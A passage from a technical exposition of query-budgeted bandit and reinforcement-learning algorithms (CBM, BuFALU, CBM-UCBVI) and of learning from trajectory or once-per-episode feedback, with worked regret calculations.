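The argument for the rounds without a query relies on the first half of the proof. Because a CBM agent never runs out of queries, it skips one only when its interval is narrow. A greedy agent may go without a query because it has none left, and then its uncertainty about the arm it is playing has no limit. The guarantee for CBM-UCB therefore holds even if an adversary sets the budget in response to the agent's behavior, as long as the arms have fixed average rewards. Efroni and colleagues leave open what is possible when an adversary also controls the rewards.

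The constants are again large. In the running example, with 4 arms, 10,000 rounds and 400 queries, the threshold for CBM-UCB is 3.2 by the last round. No agent can lose more than 1 in a round, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The threshold falls below 1 only if the budget exceeds about 4,000 queries. The simple count rule does better, because an arm's interval is 0.80 wide after 100 queries. That is still far above the 0.1 per round that the formula gives without constants and logarithms.

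### Dry roads and rain

CBM also handles the example that defeats greedy querying, in which new queries arrive only on dry trips and the greedy agent has none left for the rain. A CBM agent can treat each combination of weather and arm as a separate arm, each with a quarter of the budget. Dry trips then use at most half of the queries, and the rest accumulate until it rains. In the rain, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. After about 16 zeros, the bad arm's upper limit falls below 1 and an optimistic agent stops playing it. The total budget is about t/2, so the bad arm's quarter passes 16 queries at around round 130. The agent can choose the bad arm on at most the 65 or so rainy trips before then, plus 16 more while it collects zeros. Over 10,000 rounds, it therefore loses about 80 in reward at worst, compared with at least 2,500 for the greedy agent.

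The agent only needs to recognise that it would learn little from more grades for dry trips. It doesn't need to predict rain or account for the budget's dependence on the weather.

### Linear rewards

Counting queries per arm doesn't work in a linear bandit, because each query also provides information about other options. For these problems, Efroni and colleagues combine CBM with OFUL and call the result CBM-OFUL. The agent estimates the d unknown weights by least squares from the rewards it has asked for. It measures its uncertainty about an option x, which is a list of d numbers, by

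u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), with V = λI + Σ xₖxₖᵀ.

The sum runs over the options the agent has queried, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant. The value of u(x) is large when x is unlike any option it has queried. The interval for x has a width of about √d times u(x), up to logarithmic factors.

The agent asks if u(x) is at least v/√B(t), where v is also of order √d. In terms of widths, the threshold is therefore of order d/√B(t). (The algorithm as printed has a width threshold a quarter as high as this rule implies, but the proof uses the higher one.)

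Suppose a news site describes each story by two numbers, one for its length and one for how much it deals with sport. With λ = 1, 400 queries and descriptions of length at most 1, the agent asks when u(x) is at least 0.230. The first stories are all of average length and all about sport, so x = (0, 1). After 18 queries, u(x) for another such story is 1/√19 = 0.229, and the agent stops asking about them. Then a longer story comes up, with x = (0.6, 0.8). It is also mostly about sport, but the agent asks about it because u(x) is 0.63, which is high because the agent has no information yet about the effect of length.

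The proof that it stays within budget has the same structure as before. Over any n queries, the squares of the uncertainties u(x) add up to at most about v², whatever the options were. Each query needs a square of at least v²/B, so the agent can make at most about B queries. A more careful treatment of the logarithms removes the "about". With high probability, regret is of order

d (√T + Σₜ 1/√B(t)),

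up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for linear bandits, and it holds even if an adversary chooses both the budget and the options on offer in each round. The example with dry roads and rain is a linear bandit with d = 4, one number for each combination of weather and arm, so it is covered as well.

### Choosing the threshold for other algorithms

Efroni and colleagues give a rule of thumb for adding CBM to other optimistic algorithms. If the algorithm has regret of order αn^β over n rounds when it sees every reward, the agent should ask when its confidence interval is at least about αB(t)^(β−1) wide. This threshold is √(A/B(t)) for ordinary bandits, where α = √A and β = 1/2, and d/√B(t) for linear bandits, where α = d and β is the same.

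This threshold is the average loss per round of an algorithm that sees all its rewards for B rounds. That algorithm has a total regret of αB^β, which averages to αB^(β−1) per round. The agent asks when its uncertainty is above this threshold. With 4 arms and 400 queries the threshold is 0.1, the same as the average loss of the greedy agent while it is learning.

An informal argument shows why the budget is enough. For optimistic algorithms, the widths over n queried rounds add up to roughly the regret bound, αn^β. If each of these widths is at least αB^(β−1), then n × αB^(β−1) is at most αn^β. Dividing both sides by αn^β leaves (n/B)^(1−β) ≤ 1, so n can't exceed B. Efroni and colleagues offer this as a starting point and prove each case separately. For reinforcement learning, they use the same rule with a more complicated threshold.

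### Queries after the answer is clear

The CBM threshold depends on the budget, not on what the agent has learned. If one arm is obviously better than the rest, the agent keeps asking about it for as long as its share allows. Merlis and colleagues, who had all worked on CBM, raised this objection a few months later. They point out that with a very large budget, CBM becomes ordinary UCB and asks in every round, even though a logarithmic number of queries would be enough to identify a single best arm.

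This does no harm if unused queries are worth nothing, but a budget is often only an upper limit on something people would rather avoid. One example is a doctor who can order follow-up exams to see how well a treatment worked. Examining every patient would waste resources, so the doctor should order an exam only if it is likely to help in choosing future treatments. If each query has even a tiny fixed cost, the total cost of asking in a constant share of rounds grows in proportion to T.

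The agent could instead run a standard procedure for identifying the best arm and then stop asking. Merlis and colleagues argue that this is hard to set up when the agent doesn't know how long it will run. An agent with 400 queries should use them all to explore if it has a million rounds ahead, but if it has only 300 rounds, it needs to save some rounds for playing the arm it has found. Choosing how much to explore is even harder when the budget changes unpredictably.

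Their own algorithm is BuFALU, short for budget-feedback aware lower upper confidence bound. It queries each arm once. From then on, the agent does the following in each round:

1. It finds the arm with the highest lower limit, which is the safest choice.
2. Among the other arms, it finds the one with the highest upper limit, which is the strongest challenger.
3. If the challenger's upper limit is no higher than the safe arm's lower limit, it plays the safe arm without asking.
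4. Otherwise, it considers whichever of the two arms has the wider interval. If that arm's upper limit is more than ε(t) above the safe arm's lower limit, the agent plays it and asks for the reward. If not, it plays the safe arm without asking.

The number ε(t) controls how much uncertainty the agent tolerates. To stay within a growing query budget B(t), the designer can set ε(t) to √(6A ln t / B(t)).

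The agent with 800 rewards from arm 1 and 199 from arm 2 shows how this differs from UCB. With the intervals that Merlis and colleagues use, arm 1 has the higher lower limit, 0.486, and arm 2's upper limit, 0.728, is 0.242 above that. The agent plays arm 2 and asks for the reward if ε(t) is 0.2, but plays arm 1 without asking if ε(t) is 0.3. UCB and CBM would play arm 2 in both cases. Playing an uncertain arm helps an agent learn about it only if the agent sees the reward, so BuFALU plays the safe arm when it doesn't ask.

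As long as every arm's average lies within its interval, an arm that the agent plays without asking is at most ε(t) worse than the best arm. Suppose the challenger has the wider interval. The safe arm's average is at least its own lower limit, and if the safe arm isn't the best, the best arm's average is at most the challenger's upper limit. The difference between these two limits is at most ε(t), because otherwise the agent would have asked. A similar argument works when the safe arm has the wider interval.

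### Query counts that depend on the gap

When there is a single best arm and ε(t) falls steadily, BuFALU queries each worse arm at most about 24 ln T/Δ² times on average, where Δ is that arm's gap. It queries the best arm a similar number of times, with the smallest gap in place of Δ. For two arms with a gap of 0.3 and a million rounds, this comes to about 7,400 queries in total. Under the count rule for CBM with B(t) = t, the agent would query the better arm alone some 500,000 times.

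The bound on regret has two parts. One is the loss from the queries, which also grows with ln T. The other comes from rounds in which ε(t) is at least as large as the gap, because the agent may then play the worse arm without asking. With two arms and a gap of 0.3, this can happen only in the first 900 rounds or so if B(t) = t, but it can go on for about four million rounds if B(t) = √t.

Although a logarithmic number of queries is enough, Merlis and colleagues warn against fixing a logarithmic budget in advance, because the number required also depends on the gap Δ, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose an agent allows itself ln t queries by round t and divides them evenly among the arms. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, their lower bound implies that the agent's regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds until ln t reaches 1/(4Δ²). That takes about 500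 rounds if the gap is 0.2, but about 72 billion if it is 0.1.

In the worst case, BuFALU has the same order of regret as CBM-UCB, though it may exceed the budget by up to one query per arm. Merlis and colleagues also describe a version whose intervals depend on the variance V of each arm's rewards. Up to a constant factor, an arm then needs only 4V times its share of the budget on average. For an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, 4V is about a fifth.

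BuFALU can't save queries when two arms tie for best, because their intervals never separate. The agent keeps asking about both until ε(t) stops it, so it uses each arm's full share of the budget. An agent that knows nothing about the gaps can't avoid extra queries in this case, by the lower bound for ties. If the designer knows the smallest gap among the worse arms, setting ε(t) just below it keeps the number of queries logarithmic even with ties.

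### A test with two arms

Merlis and colleagues ran BuFALU for 100,000 rounds on a problem with one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. They set ε(t) to t^(−1/4). BuFALU made about 1/150 as many queries as CBM-UCB and a greedy agent, but had four times their regret.

Both ratios follow from the widths of the intervals. To separate the two intervals, the agent needs about 6 ln T = 69 queries of each arm, or 138 in total. The choice of ε(t) would have allowed about 22,000 queries of a single arm. An ordinary optimistic agent stops playing the bad arm after about 17 tries, because by then that arm's upper limit has dropped below the good arm's. BuFALU plays the bad arm 69 times to separate the intervals, so it loses 69 in reward instead of 17. Merlis and colleagues calculate that the exchange is worthwhile if a query costs more than 0.0025, or a quarter of a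 percent of the best arm's reward.

They also tested a variant with the same stopping test that always considers the arm with the highest upper limit. It saved almost nothing. An optimistic agent returns to the bad arm whenever that arm's upper limit catches up with the good arm's, so the two upper limits stay close. The bad arm's upper limit then remains above the good arm's lower limit, so the intervals never separate and the agent doesn't stop. Most of the saving therefore comes from deliberately playing the arm with the wider interval.

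When Merlis and colleagues added a second arm that always gives 1, BuFALU used all the queries it could and performed like the others. These problems are easy because they have no randomness and the largest possible gap, but tests with five arms and random rewards gave similar results.

Later algorithms use similar tests in larger problems. One algorithm in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) asks only while more than one action could still be the best, and learns only whether its chosen action matched an expert's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) applies a width test to pairs of answers that a person could compare, and limits the number of comparisons to order d²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. Merlis and colleagues expect the distinction between one best option and several to be too coarse for reinforcement learning,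 where many policies may be equally good or nearly so.

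## Reward queries inside an episode

In a bandit problem, the agent only has to decide whether to query each round's single reward. In a longer episode, it also has to choose which of the H steps to query, and learn the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Efroni and colleagues adapt CBM to this setting as CBM-UCBVI and CBM-ULCVI. They find that an agent that makes an average of one query per episode can have the same order of regret as an agent that sees all H rewards.

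Both algorithms extend UCBVI, the optimistic planning method that Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. In the original version, the agent knows the rewards in advance. Azar and colleagues remark that unknown random rewards would pose "no real difficulty", which is true only if the agent sees every reward it earns.

### CBM-UCBVI step by step

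In each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for every combination of state, action and step. The transition estimates use every visit so far, and the reward estimates use only the rewards it has asked for.
2. It adds two bonuses to each estimated reward, one for its uncertainty about the reward and one for its uncertainty about the transitions.
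3. It plans backwards from the last step. An action's value is its estimated reward, plus the two bonuses, plus the average value of the next state. The agent caps each state's value at the number of steps left, because no step can earn more than 1.
4. It follows the policy that looks best under these values and records the states and actions.
5. It sees the budget B(t).
6. For each of the H steps, it works out the width of the confidence interval for that step's reward. It asks for the reward if the width is at or above a threshold.

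In the truck example, suppose the agent has made enough trips to estimate correctly that pulling out leads to open road with probability 0.8, but has never queried the reward there. The bonus for the unseen reward raises the estimated value of open road to its cap of 1. Leaving out the other bonuses, the estimated value of pulling out is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.2. The agent therefore pulls out and afterwards queries the reward for the step on open road. As it observes more rewards of around 0.9, its estimate for pulling out falls towards the correct value of 1.12.

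### The two bonuses

Take one combination of state, action and step. Let n be the number of times the agent has visited it and q the number of times it has asked for the reward there. Let V be the variance of the rewards it has seen. The bonuses are

reward bonus = √(2VL/q) + 5L/q,

transition bonus = √(2H²L/n) + 5HL/n.

L is ln(12S²AHt²(t+1)/δ), where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. If q or n is zero, the formulas use 1 in its place.

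The transition bonus shrinks with every visit, but the reward bonus shrinks only when the agent queries the reward. An agent that drives the same road a thousand times without a query learns where each manoeuvre leads, but nothing about how good the manoeuvre is.

The transition bonus has an extra factor of H because an error about where an action leads can make the agent misjudge everything it earns from then on, which can be nearly H, while an error about a reward affects only one step, by at most 1. For example, if episodes have 20 steps and the agent has visited a combination 10,000 times but asked for its reward only 500 times, the transition bonus is 20/√10,000 = 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The reward bonus is at most about 0.5/√500 = 0.022, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The transition bonus is still about nine times as large as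 the reward bonus, even though the agent has seen only one reward in twenty.

The second part of the reward bonus, 5L/q, allows for rare rewards. If the agent has asked 50 times and seen only zeros, V is zero and the first part disappears. The reward might still be 1 on one visit in a hundred, since the agent would then see 50 zeros in a row about 60% of the time. The second part keeps the interval wide until the agent has asked often enough to rule this out.

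### Which steps to ask about

The width of the reward's confidence interval is twice the reward bonus. The agent asks about a step if this width is at least

L × [6√(|L_R|/B(t)) + 4SAH(ln(1 + B(t)) + 1)/B(t)],

where |L_R| is the number of combinations whose average reward is not zero.

The two parts of the threshold correspond to the two parts of the bonus. The first part resembles the bandit threshold √(A/B), with |L_R| in place of the number of arms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a combination with an average reward of zero always gives zero. Only the |L_R| combinations with nonzero averages can have random rewards and need many queries to average out noise. The second part covers all SAH combinations, because the agent must query each one a few times to learn whether its reward is zero. Efroni and colleagues note that |L_R| could also leave out combinations whose reward is always the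 same nonzero value, such as 0.7, because the proof depends on whether rewards are random.

The agent must know |L_R|, or at least an upper bound on it, because the number appears in the threshold. Setting it too low also lowers the threshold, so the agent may ask so often that it runs out of queries, while setting it too high keeps the agent within its budget but worsens its regret guarantee. SAH is always a safe choice. Efroni and colleagues leave open how to design an algorithm that adapts to an unknown number of nonzero rewards.

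In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 20 steps and a million episodes, there are SAH = 800 combinations of state, action and step. Any of them may have a nonzero reward, and the budget grows by one query per episode. The threshold starts far above the width of every interval, so the agent makes no queries in the first 4,060 episodes. In the next episode, the threshold drops just below the width of the interval for a reward the agent has never seen, and the agent queries the reward at all 20 steps.

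The constants make the rule very cautious, as they do in bandit problems. With δ = 0.05, the threshold after a million episodes is about 12, although no reward is above 1. By then the agent has queried each combination at most about 50 times, even if its rewards are as noisy as a coin toss, for a total of about 42,000 queries out of a budget of a million.

### Why the budget is enough

The proof that the agent stays within its budget is similar to the one for bandits. Let f(x) be the expression in square brackets above, with x in place of B(t). The function f decreases as x grows. Suppose the agent has made Q reward queries by the end of episode T.

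- Each time it asked, the width was at least L × f(B(t)). The budget never shrinks, so this is at least L × f(B(T)), and the Q widths add up to at least Q × L × f(B(T)).
- Each query narrows the interval for the next one. The sum of the widths is largest when the agent spreads its queries evenly, and even then it is at most Q × L × f(Q).

Together these give f(B(T)) ≤ f(Q). Since f is a falling function, Q can't be larger than B(T).

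The printed proof uses 2/q for the second part of the interval's width, but the bonus gives 10L/q, so the threshold would need a constant larger than 4 for the argument to work exactly as written. The error doesn't change the order of the regret, and the agent in the example is far from its limit.

### Where the regret comes from

As long as the confidence intervals hold, the planned values are at least as high as the true optimal values, so the loss in an episode is at most the planned value of the agent's policy minus its true value. This difference comes from the bonuses along the path. An error at one step carries over to the step before it and grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/(2H))². Over H steps these factors multiply to less than 3. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the regret is therefore at most the sum of the bonuses at every step the agent visits.

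This sum has three parts:

- **Transition bonuses.** A combination with n visits contributes about 2H√n. There are HT visits spread over SAH combinations, so the total is at most 2H√(SAH × HT) = 2√(SAH⁴T).
- **Reward bonuses at steps the agent asked about.** These shrink with each query and add up to about √(|L_R|HT), which is smaller than the first part.
- **Reward bonuses at steps the agent did not ask about.** Each of these is below the threshold, and there are at most H per episode, so episode t adds at most about H√(|L_R|/B(t)) + SAH²/B(t).

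For the third part, the agent must never want a query it can't afford, and the budget proof guarantees this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of CBM-UCBVI is therefore of order

√(SAH⁴T) + H³S²A + Σₜ [√(|L_R|H²/B(t)) + SAH²/B(t)],

up to logarithmic factors. The second term doesn't grow with T. It comes from the early episodes, when the agent has little data on the transitions. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the starting state and the budget in every episode in response to what the agent has done.

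### CBM-ULCVI

The first term is √H times larger than necessary. The transition bonus is large enough to cover a variation of H in the next state's value at every step, but the value can't vary that much at every step of an episode. If a car could gain or lose 20 points at its first junction, it can't do so again at the second, because the whole trip is worth at most 20.

Azar and colleagues had already used this observation to design a better bonus, which replaces H² with the estimated variance of the next state's value. By the law of total variance, the sum of these variances over an episode is, on average, at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². The cruder bonus uses H² at every step, which adds up to H³ over the episode.

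CBM-ULCVI uses a bonus of this kind. The agent can only estimate the variance from values that are themselves uncertain, so it keeps a lower value as well as an upper value for every state, and it enlarges the bonus where the two are far apart. The query rule stays the same. Efroni and colleagues prove that the regret is then of order

√(SAH³T) + H³S²A + Σₜ [√(|L_R|H²/B(t)) + SAH²/B(t)],

again up to logarithmic factors. In the example, the first term drops from about 2.5 million to 566,000.

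### Why one query per episode can be enough

Suppose any reward may be nonzero, so |L_R| = SAH, and the budget is B(t) = t. The sum of the terms √(|L_R|H²/B(t)) is then

√(SAH³) × Σₜ 1/√t ≤ 2√(SAH³T).

This is the same order as the first term, which would remain even if the agent saw every reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to B(t) = Ht, so seeing one in H of the rewards is enough to keep the agent's regret at the same order.

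The variances explain why the ratio is exactly H. The variances of the next state's value add up to at most H² over an episode, or H per step on average, so after n visits the transition error is around √(H/n). A reward has a variance of at most 1, so after q queries its error is around √(1/q). If the agent queries the reward on one visit in H, then q = n/H and the reward error is also around √(H/n). Querying more often would reduce the reward error but not the transition error, which would soon account for most of the regret.

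The transition error is unavoidable, and it accounts for the lower bound of order √(SAH³T) that applies even when all rewards are visible. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound with a constant of 1/(48√6). In the simplest version of the problem it constructs, the agent starts in a waiting room and chooses when to leave. It then picks an action, which leads with probability 1/2 to a good state and otherwise to a bad one, where it stays until the end of the episode. In the last part of the episode, the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives none. One action, taken at one particular step, makes the good state slightly more likely. The agent has to find this option among many, and each time it chooses another, it loses a little expected reward on each rewarded step. For larger S, a tree of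 states adds more options.

All their hard problems have the same rewards. Knowing from the start that only the good state gives a reward would not help the agent find the right action. So even an agent that needs no reward queries has regret of order √(SAH³T) on some problem.

The table gives the terms for the example with 800 combinations and a million episodes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The first term, 566,000, also applies to every row.

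| Queries | Nonzero rewards | Rewards seen by the end (at most) | Σₜ √(\|L_R\|H²/B(t)) | Σₜ SAH²/B(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per episode | 800 | 20 million | 253,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 per episode | 800 | 1 million | 1.13 million | 230,000 |
| 1 per 100 episodes | 800 | 10,000 | 11.2 million | 15.7 million |
| 1 per 100 episodes | 8 | 10,000 | 1.12 million | 15.7 million |

Quantities of the same order can still differ noticeably. Going from twenty queries per episode to one adds about 1.1 million to the sum of these terms, roughly doubling or tripling it. The ratio between the two sums stays bounded however large the problem becomes.

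The table omits the term H³S²A because it is the same in every row. It equals 3.2 million here, more than five times the first term. The first term reaches that size only after 32 million episodes, so at a million episodes we can learn little from the theorem about the effect of moving from twenty queries to one. This term is avoidable when the agent sees all rewards. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose regret is of order √(SAH³T), or HT if that is smaller, for any number of episodes. Nobody seems to have combined this algorithm with a query budget.

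The full constants are much larger. The printed bound for CBM-ULCVI multiplies most of its terms by 45L², which is around 140,000 in the example. With one query per episode and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The lower bound is also loose, since its constant would give a regret of only about 4,800 in the example. The once-per-episode result therefore describes how regret grows, but it can't predict the outcome of any experiment of realistic size.

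### Asking about one random step

The once-per-episode result applies to a total query budget, not a per-episode cap. The CBM agent in the example would break a cap of one query per episode, because it makes no queries for thousands of episodes and then asks about 20 steps at once.

A simpler rule does work under this cap. In each episode, the agent picks one of the H steps uniformly at random and asks for its reward, regardless of what it already knows. The following calculation is not from the literature, but it uses the same regret argument as the proof for CBM-ULCVI:

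1. The random choice doesn't depend on what happened in the episode, so each visit to a combination has a chance of 1/H of leading to a query. After n visits, the agent has made about n/H queries there.
2. The reward error after n visits is therefore about √(H/n), apart from logarithms.
3. Over its n visits, a combination contributes at most 2√(Hn) to the sum of the reward errors.
4. There are HT visits in total, and the sum is largest when they are spread evenly over the SAH combinations. It is then 2√H × √(SAH × HT) = 2√(SAH³T).

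This is the same as the query term for CBM with B(t) = t, or 1.13 million in the example.

The calculation has to allow for the chance that some combination gets far fewer than n/H queries. By a standard bound on coin tosses, with probability at least 1 − δ, every combination has at least half its expected number of queries once the agent has visited it 8H ln(SAHT/δ) times. Until then, the reward error is at most 1 per visit. This adds a term of order SAH² times a logarithm, or about 3 million in the example. The term is similar in size to the H³S²A term and also hardly grows with T.

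So one query per episode is enough for regret of order √(SAH³T), even when the agent can't save queries. The agent can pick the step to query at random. As it repeats a policy, the steps it visits most often are also drawn most often, so the queries go roughly where they are needed.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar method for a different problem, in which the agent asks for help instead of rewards. It takes an algorithm designed for feedback at every time step and runs it only on the feedback from randomly chosen steps. The agent asks with probability k/T at each of T time steps, so it makes k queries on average.

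### Sparse rewards

If only a few rewards are nonzero, the agent needs even fewer queries by the theorem. Suppose the budget grows by one query every SAH/|L_R| episodes, so B(t) is about t|L_R|/(SAH). Then |L_R| cancels in the sum of the terms √(|L_R|H²/B(t)), which comes to about 2√(SAH³T), the same as with dense rewards and one query per episode. If 8 of 800 combinations have nonzero rewards, the agent needs only one query every 100 episodes.

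Efroni and colleagues state this result in two inconsistent ways. Their formula for the budget is t × ⌈|L_R|/SAH⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Since |L_R| is never more than SAH, the rounded value is 1 unless every reward is zero, so the formula allows one query per episode however sparse the rewards are. Their next sentence instead gives a schedule of one query every SAH/|L_R| episodes. The theorem supports this schedule, so the rounding appears to be a mistake.

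The saving also takes a very long time to appear, because the last term of the bound, SAH²/B(t), doesn't depend on how many rewards are nonzero. In the last row of the table, this term adds up to 15.7 million, and the other terms bring the bound above HT = 20 million, the most the agent can lose in total. With the logarithm from the full theorem, the last term alone is about 85 million. It falls below the first term only after about 2.5 billion episodes without the logarithm, or about 600 billion with it.

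The agent doesn't know which 8 combinations have rewards, so it has to check all 800. At one query every 100 episodes, it needs 80,000 episodes to query each combination once. A single zero doesn't rule out an occasional reward, so the agent has to query each combination many times.

Efroni and colleagues describe the last term as minor once the budget is at least of order √T, which is correct for the growth in T but doesn't account for the size of the problem. With B(t) = √t, the last term in the example would be about 57 times the first, and more episodes would not reduce this ratio.

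### What CBM adds

Random queries can take advantage of sparse rewards too, if the budget grows steadily. Suppose the agent asks about each step with probability ε/H, or about ε queries per episode, and its reward intervals depend on the variance as they do in CBM-ULCVI. The same calculation as before gives a query term of order

√(|L_R|H²T/ε) + SAH²/ε,

up to logarithms. That matches the theorem for CBM with B(t) = εt. (To stay within a hard budget, the agent would have to ask slightly less often.) It doesn't need to know |L_R|, because that number appears only in the CBM threshold and not in the intervals. The designer still needs a rough idea of it to decide how small ε can be.

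The main argument for CBM is therefore that it handles irregular budgets. If new queries arrive only on dry trips, an agent that asks about one random step of each of those trips fails in the rain for the same reason as a greedy agent. A CBM agent saves queries instead. It can also ask about all 20 steps of a trip on an unfamiliar road, but a random rule with one query per episode can't. The guarantee covers these cases because it holds for any budget that never shrinks and any sequence of starting states.

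For steady budgets, neither the theorem nor the calculation above shows an advantage for choosing queries by uncertainty. Choosing them this way may well help in practice, since a random rule keeps using queries on things the agent already knows. But the gain would be in the constants or on easier problems, and worst-case bounds of this kind don't measure either.

### Can an agent manage with even fewer queries?

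Efroni and colleagues prove lower bounds for bandits and linear bandits, but not for reward queries in longer episodes, and no later paper seems to prove one. When any reward may be nonzero, though, the bandit bound suggests what the lower bound for longer episodes must be. The following argument is again a sketch, not a published theorem.

Suppose the next state is always random, with all S states equally likely whatever the agent does. The agent can know this from the start, so it only has to learn the rewards. Each combination of state and step is then a separate bandit problem with A arms. There are SH of these problems, and the agent faces each one about T/S times. If it has B queries and divides them evenly, each problem gets B/(SH). The bandit law gives a regret of order (T/S)√(A × SH/B) for each problem, which adds up to

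HT√(SAH/B).

Dividing the queries unevenly would only increase the worst-case total. With B = T, or one query per episode, the result is √(SAH³T), the same order as the unavoidable loss from the transitions. With one query every 100 episodes, the result is ten times as high. If rewards are dense, one query per episode is therefore about the fewest an agent can have before its worst-case regret starts to rise. The bound for CBM-ULCVI would then be the best possible in this case, apart from logarithms and the terms that hardly grow with T.

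These results all concern the worst case. The method of Merlis and colleagues, which saves queries by stopping them once the best arm is clear, is for bandits only, and nobody seems to have proved a similar result for longer episodes. Most later theory on scarce rewards has studied feedback that adds several rewards together. This work began with *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), where the agent sees one total per episode. It continues with *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026), where the agent sees the total but not the states it passed through.

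## One score for many steps

An evaluator can also save effort by giving a single score to many steps. A passenger may not want to grade each of 20 manoeuvres but may be willing to score the whole trip. The agent then has to work out which manoeuvres contributed to the score. Trajectory feedback gives one score for the whole episode, while segment feedback divides the episode into m equal parts and scores each part. In both cases the scores arrive in every episode, so the agent doesn't decide when to ask for them.

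### Recovering rewards from totals

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni and colleagues assume that the score is the sum of the rewards in the episode. The agent also sees the states it visited and the actions it took. Average rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the agent has SA average rewards to learn instead of SAH.

Suppose each trip consists of five manoeuvres, each either a merge or a turn. A trip with three merges and two turns scores 3.1, and a trip with one merge and four turns scores 2.7. If the scores contain no noise, a merge must be worth 0.7 and a turn 0.5. If every trip had three merges and two turns, the agent would know what such a trip is worth but not the value of each manoeuvre, since a merge worth 0.9 and a turn worth 0.2 would also give a total of 3.1.

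Real totals are noisy, so the agent uses least squares. Let dₖ be the list of visit counts in episode k, with one number for each combination of state and action, and let yₖ be the total reward. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = V⁻¹ Σ dₖyₖ, with V = λI + Σ dₖdₖᵀ.

This is the same estimate as in a linear bandit. Each policy is an option described by the list of its average visits, and the rewards are the unknown weights. However, the estimate here uses the visits that actually happened. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate a policy's average visits, but it can count the visits in a finished episode. Errors about the transitions therefore don't distort the reward estimates.

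### Optimism is hard to compute

The optimistic version of the method picks the policy that maximizes estimated value plus a bonus proportional to √(dᵀV⁻¹d), where d lists the policy's average visits. When the agent knows the transitions, its regret is of order SAH√T, up to logarithmic factors.

That policy is hard to find because the bonus, unlike those in UCBVI, belongs to the whole policy and doesn't split into steps, so the agent can't plan backwards. For example, after many trips with three merges and two turns, the agent is sure about that mixture but still unsure about merges and turns individually. Finding the best policy under such a bonus means maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general.

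Efroni and colleagues therefore turn to Thompson sampling, which replaces the bonus with random noise. In each episode, the agent adds noise to its reward estimates, with more noise in the directions it knows least about, and plans as if the noisy estimates were the true rewards. Planning is then as easy as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The noise sometimes makes an unfamiliar policy look good, so the agent tries it. The regret bound increases by a factor of √(SA), to (SA)^(3/2) H√T. With 10 states and 4 actions, this factor is about 6.3.

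If the transitions are unknown too, the agent adds a transition bonus like UCBVI's to each reward estimate. This algorithm, UCBVI-TS, combines optimism about the transitions with Thompson sampling for the rewards. Its regret is of order

S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√T

when SA is at least H. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, this comes to about 72 million, more than three times the 20 million that the agent can lose at most.

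Generating the noise takes the most computation in each episode, about (SA)³ operations. A variant recomputes the estimates only when new data have doubled the determinant of V. In the same example, that happens at most about 760 times in a million episodes, and updating less often hardly affects the regret bound.

Later work improved these bounds. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) lists matching upper and lower bounds of √(SAH⁴T) for the case where an adversary sets the rewards and the agent knows the transitions. In 2025, Zhang, Chen and others proved a nearly optimal bound for rewards with fixed averages, even when the transitions are unknown.

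### One thumbs up or down per episode

A person may find even a total hard to give. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji and colleagues study an agent that learns only whether an episode was good or bad. They describe the whole episode by a list of d numbers, φ, and assume that the chance of a "good" label is

μ(w·φ), where μ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

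The weights w are unknown. The function μ is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0.

The agent's aim is to collect as many "good" labels as possible, which isn't the same as earning the highest total. Suppose a car reaches a junction with a running total of either +3 or −3, depending on traffic. It can then drive on, which adds nothing, or try a risky overtaking manoeuvre, which adds 4 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 4 otherwise. Overtaking loses 0.8 on average, so a car that maximises its total never does it. The chances of a good label are different:

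| Running total | Drive on | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 56% |
| −3 | 5% | 29% |

At the same junction, a car should take risks if it is behind but not if it is ahead. The best policy may therefore depend on the history of the episode as well as the current state, which makes the set of policies to search vastly larger.

The optimistic algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues has regret that grows with √T, but finding its policy in each episode may be computationally infeasible. They also give an efficient version for the case where φ is a sum of contributions from each step and the agent can explore every direction of φ. In episode t, this version follows an exploration policy with probability 1/t^(1/3). The extra exploration makes regret grow with T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T.

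The bound for the first algorithm includes the term √κ × d^(3.5) × √T, where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope the curve can have in the problem. If φ has a separate entry for each of 800 combinations of state, action and step, this term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until about 10²¹ episodes, even with the most favourable κ. The theorem shows that learning from such labels is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels are needed in practice.

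*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends this approach to scores with several levels, which carry more information than binary labels and are still easy to give. The best policy may again depend on the history.

### A thumb for each segment

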